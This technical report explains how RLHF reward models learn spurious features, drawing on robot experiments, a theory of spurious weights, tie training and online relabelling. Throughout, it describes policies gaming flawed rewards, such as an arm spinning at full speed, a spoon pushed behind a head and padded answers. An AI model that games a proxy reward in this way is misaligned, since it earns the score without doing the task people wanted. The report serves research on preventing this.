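# Online preference learning as a remedy for causal confusion in reward models

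## How reward models learn the wrong feature

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write as a formula. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour, such as two answers to a question or two clips of a robot arm, and pick the better one. A neural network learns from these choices to score behaviour, and the system then trains to get high scores. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and video games, and it later became a standard stage in making chatbots such as ChatGPT.

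A reward model is trained on people's choices but not their reasons. If the better answers in the data also happen to be longer, a model that scores length will match people's choices almost as often as one that scores quality, and a system trained on its scores will pad its answers. One proposed remedy, online preference learning, is to keep showing people the system's current answers, let them mark down padding when it first appears, and update the reward model with their judgments.

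### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. It starts with a policy, the system being trained, that already behaves sensibly, such as a language model that can follow instructions. Labellers (people, or in many experiments a program standing in for them) then compare pairs of outputs, and engineers fit a reward model, a network that scores outputs, to those preferences. Finally, the policy produces behaviour, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

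The reward model r takes a piece of behaviour and returns one number. The labels are not numbers, though. They record only that A beat B. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so the probability that a labeller prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices probable. The loss on each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. For a gap of 3, the loss is about 0.05 if the model favours the response the labeller chose and about 3.05 if it favours the other, so the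 pairs that the model gets wrong dominate the adjustment. The loss does not depend on why labellers chose as they did, so the model can reduce it by using any feature that tends to differ between winners and losers.

The reward model is a proxy for the true reward, which is what people want or, in an experiment, a known scoring rule used in its place. Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective and warns of overoptimisation, in which training on the proxy continues past the point where the true reward stops rising. A common safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the current policy and ρ the original language model. The penalty grows as the policy favours answers that the original model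 would rarely have given, and was intended partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid.

### What "online" means

The word "online" causes trouble in this literature, because researchers use it for procedures that have very different effects on a faulty reward model.

"Online" preference learning often means only that the policy generates fresh samples throughout training while a frozen reward model scores them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, and point out that such sampling cannot add information missing from the original preference data. It still often produces better policies, which they attribute mainly to tasks where judging an answer is easier than producing one, so that a reward model is easier to learn than a good policy. But if the frozen model rewards arm speed, it will keep rewarding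 every fast arm movement the policy produces. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes the same procedure as offline and reserves "online" for training that can query humans along the way.

Ziegler and colleagues had labellers judge samples from the current policy while it trained. They fitted the reward model once at the start and 19 more times as labels came in. They worried that a reward model fitted to the original model's text would have to score quite different text once the policy had changed. On one summarisation task, labellers preferred the policy trained with this online data 71% of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's samples. On two tasks about writing style, labellers preferred the two versions about equally. These results measure overall preferences between policies, so they do not show which features either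 reward model relied on.

Labelling can also proceed in successive batches. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares offline, periodic and online schedules, using a large reward model to simulate the human choices. The offline version gathers every choice on samples from the starting policy, fits the reward model and then optimises the policy. The periodic version gathers 400 batches of 64 choices, fits the reward model to all the choices so far, retrains the policy, and collects the next 400 batches from the new policy. The online version makes a small update to the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64.

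In this report, online preference learning means updating the reward model with judgements of the current policy's behaviour from a source other than the reward model. This feedback is what matters for a spurious correlation, and a frozen reward model does not receive it, even when the samples are fresh. Labelling can be continuous or in batches, and one cycle of sampling, labelling, refitting and retraining is called a round. Offline preference learning fits the reward model once, to pairs collected before the policy trains.

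### Causal confusion and reward misidentification

A causal feature of behaviour makes it better or worse by the true reward, while a spurious feature correlates with preferred behaviour in the data without making it better. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for telling them apart: if a feature is spurious, changing it while holding the causal features fixed should not change people's preferences. Its examples for language models are length, politeness and agreement with the user. Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on such features instead of the causal ones.

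*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives a small example. An agent carrying a glass of water crosses a grid towards a goal cell. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, still water predicts success, so a reward model can fit the labels by scoring the water. An agent trained on that reward can earn it by stopping anywhere. Chen and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and found that its performance depended mostly on how many runs learned the spurious goal. On a version of the task with lava in the grid, the standard method's average return was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The preference data were consistent with both rewards, and which one a run learned depended partly on chance.

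Ordinary preference data don't include the reasons behind each preference, and one response is to collect them. Hwang et al. (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, added stated reasons to the preferences and improved reward accuracy by up to 1.5 times over baseline methods when conditions changed.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, named the failure reward misidentification, in which a learned reward predicts held-out labels well but yields bad behaviour once a policy optimises it. Causal confusion is one cause of this outcome. Another is a reward model combining causal features in the wrong way.

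### High test accuracy, failed tasks

Tien and colleagues used simulated robot tasks whose true reward they knew. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target, and the true reward penalizes distance from the target and motor effort. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded its behaviour with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. This gave 324 recordings, which make 52,326 preference pairs when each is paired with every other. A program labelled each pair by the true reward, so human error and taste did not affect the labels. The reward model was a small network that scored each moment of a recording and added up the scores. The researchers tested it on 1,770 pairs drawn from 60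 other recordings. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and, for comparison, another on the true reward, each for a million steps.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

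Overfitting does not explain the gap, since accuracy on unseen pairs was close to accuracy on the training pairs. Nor did reinforcement learning fail to find high-scoring behaviour, since the learned reward rated the failed policy above the yardstick policy. In Reacher, the learned reward gave 45.0 to the failed policy and 3.4 to the yardstick, while the true reward gave them −42.7 and −5.6.

Smaller datasets of 780 and 7,140 pairs did worse still, though only Feeding gained much from the extra data, its success rate going from 0.06 to 0.44 to 0.60. Reacher crept from 0.04 to 0.10, and Itch Scratching stayed near zero throughout. (For a simplified class of models, Moya and colleagues prove that more pairs from the same source do not remove the spurious weight, which is how strongly the score depends on a spurious feature.)

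Reward models do not always learn the wrong feature. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as a direct input. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward roughly aligned with the true one. The policy trained on the largest set still ran badly, but the learned reward gave it only 191, compared with 816 for the reference policy, so the fault lay with the reinforcement learning. Learning a reward seems to be much easier when the true reward is simple and the model directly receives its one important feature.

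The experiments used small networks with hand-picked measurements as inputs and averaged results over three seeds, so the exact success rates should not carry over to other settings. The direction of the result is harder to dismiss, because the labels were perfect and the reward model had all the information it needed.

### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. The true reward does not depend on joint speed. In the training recordings, however, high speed was slightly more common at moments of high reward, and the reward model had learned to predict slightly higher reward as the speed of either joint increased.

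A slight slope barely lowers test accuracy on the recordings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores each moment as minus the distance to the target plus 0.05 times the joint speed. If speeds in the recordings run from 0 to 4, the speed term is worth at most 0.2 and rarely changes which of two recordings scores higher. But a policy trained on this score can raise the speed to 100, where the speed term is worth 5 at every moment, more than the arm could ever gain by reaching the target. Tien and colleagues found the same combination of a small positive slope and a very large range of speeds in Reacher, although the learned reward there was a nonlinear network with other faults too (it rewarded one of the motor torques that it should have penalised).

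One comparison shows that the reward model was accurate only in a narrow range of cases. It correctly gave a lower score to a recording in which the arm just folded than to one in which the arm reached the target. But it scored a third recording, in which the arm folded and also spun, far above both.

In Feeding, the reward model made a different error. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a causal feature, but the reward should depend on the distance between them, whichever side the spoon is on. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so ranking them by distance to the mouth or by how far the spoon had moved in that direction gave the same order, and the reward model learned the direction. A correct reward would start to fall once the spoon passed the mouth, but the learned reward kept rising at nearly the same rate, so the robot got more reward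 for moving the spoon on towards the back of the person's head than for feeding the person. The Itch Scratching reward model made a similar error of direction and also put spurious weight on two of the arm's joints, and the resulting policy turned the last section of the arm in circles near the itch.

In each case, optimisation led the policy to states that were absent from the reward model's training data. Held-out accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test recordings came from the same spoiled expert as the training recordings, and that expert does not spin at full speed or reach behind a head. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, at strengths from 0.01 to 10, but this made the behaviour worse. The penalty came from a second network, trained in advance and then frozen, and the policy exploited that network's errors too.

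### What made the confusion worse

Distractor features are inputs with no bearing on the true reward, such as joint angles and joint speeds in Reacher. Removing all of them improved the Reacher policy drastically, and its performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing distractors did not improve the Feeding policy, as expected, because its main error involved a causal feature. Itch Scratching failed even with no distractors, perfect labels and every causal input available. Its policy improved sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating that the robot had just scratched, which the network could in principle have worked out from the other inputs. Removing inputs therefore helps when someone knows which ones are irrelevant and those inputs are causing the problem.

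Tien and colleagues also varied the simulated labeller. One sampled its choices from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, one gave more weight to the end of a recording, one skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor, and one flipped 10% of its labels. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. The first labeller mislabelled under 3% of pairs, and its reward model did at least as well on the test as the one fitted to perfect labels. In Feeding, the distance between the learned and true reward functions helps to explain this. The model fitted to the noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the other model on the training recordings (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). Noise was also associated with a larger shift away from the training data in Feeding when distractors were present, but not in Reacher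 with the largest dataset, so its effect probably varies.

Hiding causal features did the clearest damage. When the reward model for Feeding had no inputs describing the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate was 0.04. A policy trained on the true reward reached 0.99 without seeing the food either, so the reward model was what needed the information. With all the causal inputs restored, the policy trained on the learned reward reached 0.97. The main experiment, which evidently used a different configuration, reached only 0.60. Tien and colleagues also found that Feeding, with the largest dataset, was the only task that improved steadily with a bigger reward network. Better fitting may therefore correct some misidentification, but it can't make up for a missing input, because no label can teach a reward model to score food that it has no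 measurement of.

The spinning arm seems a more promising case for online preference learning. The reward model could measure both the joint speed and the distance to the target, but its training data had no pair in which a fast-spinning arm lost to one that reached the target. Such a pair would have been easy to make, since the trained policy often produced the spinning and the program with the true reward would have ranked it lower. However, a preliminary trial of a similar approach by Tien and colleagues did not fix the misidentification, so it is unclear whether labels on the spinning arm itself would have repaired the reward.

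## Why more offline comparisons may not help

Tien and colleagues' Reacher data had no pair in which a spinning arm lost. Collecting more pairs might add some, but much larger datasets barely helped in that task. Whether more data of the same kind can ever work depends on why the reward model relies on the spurious feature. Moya and colleagues give a mathematical account in which it cannot, but their theorem has an important exception that helps clarify which data would work.

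### Where the spurious weight comes from

The analysis covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When scores are weighted sums of features, the same equations describe DPO and an ordinary reward model, up to a constant.

Suppose a reward model gives an answer the score θ·φ, where φ is a vector of the answer's causal and spurious features and θ contains a weight for each feature. The loss on a pair of answers is −log σ(θ·Δφ), where Δφ is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and σ(z) is the Bradley–Terry probability that an answer is preferred when it scores z higher than the other.

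Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of Δφ with strength 1 − σ(θ·Δφ). For small gaps this strength is about 1/2 − z/4, with an error below 0.02 for gaps up to 1. Averaged over all pairs, the pushes balance when

Σθ = 2μ

The vector μ is the average of Δφ, so it gives how much more of each feature the winners have than the losers on average. The matrix Σ holds the second moments of Δφ, the average products of the differences in each pair of features. The equation describes training on unlimited comparisons, so a spurious weight in its solution does not come from a small sample.

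With one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length, the equation can be solved by hand. Let m_q and m_l be the average differences in quality and length between winner and loser, a and b the mean squares of those differences, and k the mean of their product. Then

weight on length = 2(a·m_l − k·m_q) / (ab − k²)

Moya and colleagues call the two terms mean spurious bias and correlation leakage. Mean spurious bias, a·m_l, is present whenever winners are longer on average. It acts from the first step of training, when every weight is zero and the update is proportional to μ. Correlation leakage, k·m_q, is present whenever length and quality vary together. They describe it as weight meant for causal features leaking into spurious ones, but when longer answers tend to be better, k is positive and leakage lowers the weight on length.

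The paper's main theorem is that if either m_l or k is nonzero, the weight on length is "generically" nonzero, meaning nonzero except when the two terms cancel exactly.

### The error that remains

A spurious weight does no damage while the correlation lasts. Moya and colleagues therefore split a model's error on new data into two parts. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample, and their bound on it shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs. Shift error is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new data, and it does not depend on the number of training pairs. If the causal features behave as before, the first-order change in the model's objective is half the spurious weight times the change in m_l. A weight on length adds noise to the scores once length no longer correlates with quality, and it makes the model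 score bad answers higher if length comes to correlate with them. Training a policy on the reward can cause such a shift without any change in the outside world, as happened with the spinning arm.

Two experiments show how more offline comparisons can fail to help. In the first, a small neural network was trained on features that a fixed random network had scrambled, so that no single input was the spurious feature. It was then tested on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. It chose the better option about 25% of the time after 2,000 training pairs and still about 25% after 128,000, whereas guessing would have given 50%.

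The second experiment tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on fictional hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which of two hotels was better for the user. Street number, building age, lobby size, number of employees and a few other attributes had no effect on quality but were almost perfectly correlated with it in training. After DPO on 5,000 pairs, the model picked the better hotel 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. They did not vary the number of ordinary pairs, so this experiment shows that the model relied on spurious attributes, but not that it would keep doing so with more data.

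### When the two channels cancel

The researchers' post about the work, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* (2026), claims that if answers have an "actually good" score and a correlated "looks good" score, training will put weight on looking good even when the labels perfectly match actual goodness and the data are unlimited. This is false in at least one simple case.

Suppose labellers follow a Bradley–Terry model in the causal features alone. They choose A over B with probability σ(θ*·d), where d is A's features minus B's and θ* holds the true weights, with zero for length. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice is then 2σ(θ*·d) − 1, or about (θ*·d)/2 for small gaps. The winner-minus-loser difference is d multiplied by the choice, so its average is

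μ ≈ ½Σθ*

Putting this into Σθ = 2μ gives Σθ = Σθ*, so the learned weights equal the true ones and length gets no weight.

For example, suppose the differences in quality and length each have a mean square of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the true weight on quality is 0.5. Winners are then about 0.25 better than losers on average and about 0.2 longer. Mean spurious bias contributes 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 and leakage subtracts 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so they cancel. Winners are longer only because better answers tend to be longer, so once the model scores quality correctly, length doesn't help it predict the winner.

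The result also holds without the small-gap approximation. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the labellers' real ones. Only the true weights achieve this, unless some combination of features is always the same for both answers in a pair. With noise-free labels, as long as pairs of every kind occur, the only weighted sum that ranks them all correctly is one that ignores length.

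Moya and colleagues acknowledge exact cancellation in an appendix, but set it aside as a case of measure zero, meaning that μ and Σ picked at random would almost never produce it. But in real data, the labellers' choices link μ and Σ. Labellers who judge only the causal features, as people collecting preference data hope they will, produce the cancellation every time.

### Why the experiments still found spurious weight

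If the cancellation argument is right, the experiments must depart from its assumptions somewhere, and the appendices show that most of them do.

In the simulations that agree best with the theorem, either the labels depended partly on the spurious features or there was no labeller. Where there was no labeller, the researchers drew winner-minus-loser differences directly from a distribution with a preset mean μ, so nothing required μ to depend on Σ.

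In the neural-network test, labels came from a hidden quality score that the network never received. Its inputs were ten causal measurements of quality, each with noise as large as the spread of quality itself, and a spurious shortcut with very little noise. If the shortcut was six times the quality plus noise of 0.15, as the listed settings suggest, it predicted quality to within about 0.03, while an average of the ten causal measurements was accurate only to about 0.32. Relying on the shortcut was therefore the best way to predict the training labels, and increasing the data to 128,000 pairs could not change that.

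The hotel labels were correct and the text contained every causal attribute, but the researchers calculated the spurious attributes from each hotel's true quality, with a correlation strength of 0.99. Pairs in which the better hotel had the smaller lobby and fewer staff must therefore have been rare, and training used each pair once.

A small reward-learning example is an extreme case of this. In all three kinds of comparison it uses, one causal feature and the spurious feature either change together or not at all. The true weights are 0.1 on the causal feature and 0 on the spurious one, but weights of 0 and 0.1, or 0.05 each, would predict every label equally well.

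One simulation did meet the assumptions of the cancellation case: its labels depended only on causal features, and its spurious features were correlated with them. The spurious weight rose early in training, overshot the predicted value and then drifted down, but was still too high after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to score gaps that had grown too large for their approximation. Cancellation would also produce this drift. Length would gain weight at first because winners are longer, then lose it as the weight on quality caught up, and the run may have ended before this process was complete.

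Another result is harder to reconcile with the cancellation argument, which predicts almost no loss of accuracy. According to the listed settings for a test of deployment error, the labels again depended only on causal features, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the spurious ones. When that correlation was reversed, accuracy settled just below 50%, even with 50,000 training pairs. Either the data differed from that description or some other part of the set-up created the spurious weight.

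### Three sources of spurious weight

The cancellation requires pairs that distinguish the features, labels that depend only on the causal ones, and a model that can measure and represent those causal features. If any of these is missing, the model can learn a spurious weight.

An offline dataset may contain too few separating pairs, which are pairs where the spurious feature does not follow the causal one. Examples are a short, good answer against a long, bad one, or two equally good answers of different lengths. If there are no such pairs, the data cannot determine how to divide the weight between the two features. If there are a few, more data of the same kind helps, but very slowly. At a correlation of 0.99, estimating the weight on length takes about 50 times as many pairs as it would if the features were uncorrelated.

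Training time also matters. With two equally variable features and the same correlation, the sum of their weights converges about 200 times faster than the difference between them. If training stops after the sum has converged but before the difference has changed much, the model gives half the weight to length, even if its labels were perfect. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect because the penalty is smaller when weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is all on one.

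**Labels or data collection may favour the spurious feature.** Solving Σθ = 2μ returns whatever weights the labellers used. Suppose winners in the earlier example are 0.25 longer on average instead of 0.2. The weight on length then rises from 0 to about 0.28, and the weight on quality falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. A small bias in the average can therefore reflect a large one in the labellers' judgement. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an automated judge that favours long answers. Without any unbiased labels, more judgements only make the biased estimate more precise.

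The way comparisons are collected can introduce bias even when each judgement is fair. If someone discards pairs according to which answer won, for instance by keeping more of the pairs in which the longer answer won, the remaining labels favour longer answers. Comparing an unusual mix of answers is not enough to introduce this bias, because a fair labeller still judges each pair on quality.

More offline comparisons may not help if the reward model cannot measure or represent the causal features. Suppose the labels depend on quality but the model receives only length. In the same example, it would give length a weight of 0.4, which would be the correct weight for predicting the labels. The Feeding reward model without food measurements faced this problem. A model may also receive the right measurements but be unable to combine them properly. A spurious feature can then make up for part of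 the error.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) derives similar requirements from causal inference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask when recorded preferences are enough to predict how people would judge answers they have never seen. One condition is latent positivity, which requires every combination of the underlying features of the prompt and the two answers to have some chance of appearing. If work-related prompts always get formal answers, no number of comparisons can separate the effect of topic from that of tone. If they nearly always do, the effects can be separated in principle, but estimating them takes a lot of data. A reward model that is a weighted sum of features only needs features that don't always vary together. A neural network needs much broader coverage because its scores can follow a different pattern where there is no data, and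 the Reacher recordings had no data where the arm spun at full speed.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also require that no hidden trait of the labellers affects both which texts they judge and what they prefer. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings could learn that jargon is good in general. This can happen whenever people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves, which is a common way to collect preferences. Their remaining main condition is that the underlying features capture everything in the text that determines the reward, which corresponds to the need for a model that can measure those things.

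### Ties as separating pairs

Researchers can add separating pairs without waiting for a new policy to produce them. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features and chooses each pair's winner by coin flip. Tie training doesn't change the loss function.

Random labels on pairs of equally good answers penalise any score gap between the two. With a gap of 3, the loss averages about 1.55 over the two possible labels. With no gap, it is 0.69 either way. Since the answers have the same quality, the model can close the gap only by relying less on whatever else differs between them. Nobody has to identify that feature, as long as it differs between the answers in some of the tied pairs. Methods that penalise listed shortcuts, such as the one Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) propose in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based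 Reward Learning*, need a way to measure each shortcut.

In the equilibrium equation, ties add to the spurious part of Σ and leave the direction of μ unchanged. In the simplest case, where spurious differences are equally variable in every direction, the spurious weight shrinks to at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)τ)

of its former size. Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ and τ are the variances of the spurious differences in ordinary pairs and in ties. If ties vary five times as much, making them 30% of the data cuts the weight to about a third. The proof also assumes that adding ties does not strengthen the remaining push towards the spurious features, which could happen with several correlated features and badly chosen ties.

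In the cancellation case, ties don't change the solution, because the correct weights already give both answers in a tie the same score. Ties also make the solution easier to reach. When length and quality have a correlation of 0.99, replacing 10% of the pairs with ties that vary as much in length makes the variation in length not explained by quality about six times as large.

Moya and colleagues repeated the hotel test with ties as 30% of the training data. In one version, the tied hotels had very different spurious attributes. In the other, these attributes depended on quality as usual, so tied hotels had similar ones.

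| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differ little | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties that differ greatly | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The ties were added to the 5,000 ordinary pairs, so the first row had less data than the others. The lower two rows had equal amounts, so the gap of nearly 10 points between them in the reversed test must come from the kind of tie. In a separate sweep, accuracy on that test rose from 64.1% with no ties to 86.4% when half the data were ties, and about half of that gain came from the first 10%. In the neural-network test, making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy under reversal from about 25% to about 70%, once there were 32,000 pairs.

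The table suggests that the repair was incomplete. A model that ignored the spurious attributes should do equally well on all three tests, but the model trained on strongly contrasting ties did worst when the correlation was absent. Those ties gave one hotel the best value of every spurious attribute and the other the worst, so they penalised only the attributes' combined effect. The model could still have scored hotels higher for large lobbies and lower for new buildings, with the two errors offsetting each other until the attributes varied separately. More varied ties would test this explanation.

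Someone also has to recognise when two answers are tied. The post suggests letting labellers mark two answers as about equally good. According to the post, some companies probably already collect such labels but leave them out of training. Another option is to have a language model change an answer in many ways while keeping its quality the same, and then check that it did. Pressing labellers to choose between nearly equal answers would be risky, because a slight preference for longer answers is most likely to decide the choice when the answers are close in quality.

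Because ties depend on labellers' judgement, they can only partly correct biased labels. If labellers can tell only how good an answer looks after careful study, the answers they tie will look equally good after careful study, but may differ in quality. Training on these ties can reduce the reward for answers that look good only at a glance, but the researchers accept that it cannot correct errors that remain after careful study. Ties also cannot supply a causal feature that the model has no way to measure. If a spurious feature is the best available evidence of quality, suppressing it may reduce accuracy while the correlation lasts.

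### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties teach the model much more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that a tie between two answers changes the model's weights in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is the model's current score gap between them. A tie therefore has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally, and the effect levels off for large gaps.

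Adding a tie can also occasionally increase the model's reliance on spurious features, because the tie pushes on the spurious weights while the ordinary pairs make the model readjust its causal weights, and the two changes combine. The researchers calculate each tie's influence, the predicted reduction in that reliance when the tie gets a small weight in training. For a fixed number of ties, choosing those with the largest influence works best, as long as their total weight stays small. In theory the calculation requires knowing the spurious features and the curvature of the loss, so for neural networks the researchers estimate both, using a held-out set of ties to measure the reliance.

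A rule that takes less computation selects the ties with the largest score gaps in either direction, using only the model's scores. If the spurious differences between tied answers are normally distributed with the same pattern of variation as the training data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), where m is its score gap. A tie with a gap of 2 then has about 76 times the expected influence of one with a gap of 0.2. Ties with equal gaps can still differ in influence, so the rule is best only on average and among rules that use only the gaps.

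In linear models, neural networks and language models, both rules needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce spurious reliance by about the same amount. The researchers made their candidate ties by changing the spurious features of each preferred answer in a known way. Choosing among ties saves training effort, but someone must first know of a change that does not affect the answer's quality.

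## How labels on current behaviour correct the reward

Online preference learning also supplies separating pairs, without anyone having to construct them. If a reward model gives weight to length, training on its scores makes the policy's answers longer, until some of them are long and bad. Labellers compare these with shorter, better answers and rank the long ones lower. Engineers add the new pairs to the data and refit the reward model, which can no longer match the labels while rewarding length. The policy then trains on the new scores, which no longer favour padding.

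Researchers have often suggested this remedy without working it out in detail. Tien and colleagues recommend "interactive techniques that iteratively or actively query for feedback" to help a model tell causal features from their correlates. They call such techniques widely popular, but say only that these techniques may ease some of the problems. Moya and colleagues leave open the narrower question of whether an algorithm could pick out useful ties during training, which would not require labels on the current policy's behaviour. Their later method for choosing ties doesn't require such labels either, because it scores the candidates with a model trained once on the original pairs.

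### One round, worked through

Suppose again that the reward model's score is a weighted sum of quality and length. In every offline pair, one answer is one unit better and one unit longer than the other. Labellers judge quality alone and pick the better answer 88% of the time.

In the Bradley–Terry model, 88% corresponds to a score gap of 2, so the true weights are 2 for quality and 0 for length. But the data determine only the sum of the weights, so weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all predict the labels equally well. Fitting the model with a light penalty on large weights gives 1 and 1.

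The policy now trains on this reward and learns to pad an answer, making it three units longer and one unit worse. The reward model scores the padded answer 2 higher than the original (3 for the length, minus 1 for the quality). Under the true weights, it should score 2 lower. The reward model therefore predicts that labellers will choose the padded answer 88% of the time, but they choose it 12% of the time.

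Once the new pairs are in the data, the weights have to satisfy two equations:

weight on quality + weight on length = 2

−(weight on quality) + 3 × (weight on length) = −2

Adding them gives 4 × (weight on length) = 0, so the correct weights are 0 on length and 2 on quality.

Training reaches the correct weights in two overlapping stages. The average loss on the new pairs is about 1.89 with the old weights, against 0.37 with the correct ones, so the new pairs dominate the first updates. They lower the weight on length three times as fast as they raise the weight on quality, because the two answers in each pair differ by three units of length and one of quality. The sum of the weights therefore falls below 2, and the old pairs push both weights up until it returns to 2.

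The effect on the policy depends on how it is trained. Under the drift penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used, the best policy's odds of giving one answer instead of another are the original model's odds multiplied by exp(score gap/β). With β = 1, the faulty reward multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the plain one by about 7.4, while the corrected reward multiplies them by about 0.14. The corrected reward neither raises nor lowers the score for padding that doesn't harm quality, so only the drift penalty will pull back a policy that has already learned to add it.

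### What one round can miss

Labels on new behaviour correct the reward only if that behaviour breaks the old correlation between length and quality. If the policy had produced an answer three units longer and three units better, its labels would again determine only that the weights sum to 2, and the model would rely on length as much as before.

There also have to be enough new labels. With unlimited data and no penalty on the weights, any share of corrective pairs gives the right answer, but a penalty can leave the weights only partly corrected when that share is small. Suppose the penalty is 0.0005 times the sum of the squared weights, added to the average loss per pair. The weight on length then falls from 1 to about 0.41 if one pair in a thousand is corrective, and to about 0.09 if one in a hundred is. Having few labels also adds sampling error. With 100 corrective labels and the sum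 of the weights known, the estimated weight on length has a standard error of about 0.08.

A second spurious feature causes more trouble. Suppose the better answer in each offline pair is also one unit more polite. Three weights now have to add up to 2, and the light penalty makes each of them 0.67. The policy pads its answers as before, without changing their politeness, and labellers reject the padding at the same rate. Refitting to both kinds of pair gives these weights:

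| | Quality | Length | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline pairs only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After labels on padded answers | 1.31 | −0.23 | 0.92 |
| After labels on over-polite answers too | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first round of labels, all of them fair, removes the reward for length but strengthens the reward for politeness. Fitting the old pairs still requires a total of 2, and politeness explains them as well as quality does. The first round also leaves a small penalty on length, which lets the model match the new labels with a smaller weight on quality. The last row assumes that the policy then exaggerates politeness, producing answers three units more polite and one unit worse, and that labellers also reject these. A single round can therefore strengthen one spurious correlation while removing another, and the loop's success depends on its continuing until the policy has exploited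 each one and labellers have rejected the resulting answers.

### The expert in the passenger seat

The same idea appeared earlier in imitation learning, where a policy learns to act by copying an expert. A policy trained only on recordings of the expert soon makes mistakes that lead it into situations the recordings don't cover. In DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, the policy runs, the expert says what to do in the states the policy reached, and the policy trains again with those answers added to the data.

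*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) connected this problem with spurious features. In its example, a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the expert's recorded actions well but drives badly, while the same network with the dashboard masked out drives well. DAgger would expose the mistake, because the learner would approach a pedestrian with the light off and fail to brake, and the expert would label that state "brake".

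They also cite a driving-simulator test by Wang and colleagues. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it had about twice as many collisions when it drove the simulated car (6.5 against 3.4, with a wide spread). This resembles the failure in Reacher.

DAgger has the expert label whatever states the learner visits. De Haan and colleagues wanted to request only labels that would settle which inputs matter. With n inputs, each either a cause of the expert's action or not, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network to imitate the expert under random masks, each hiding some of the inputs, so that it could act according to any of these sets. They then ran a mixture of the masked policies, found the states where the policies' actions differed most, and asked the expert what to do in those states. To avoid testing all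 2ⁿ masks separately, they used a simple model that scored each input by how well the masks that left it visible matched the expert.

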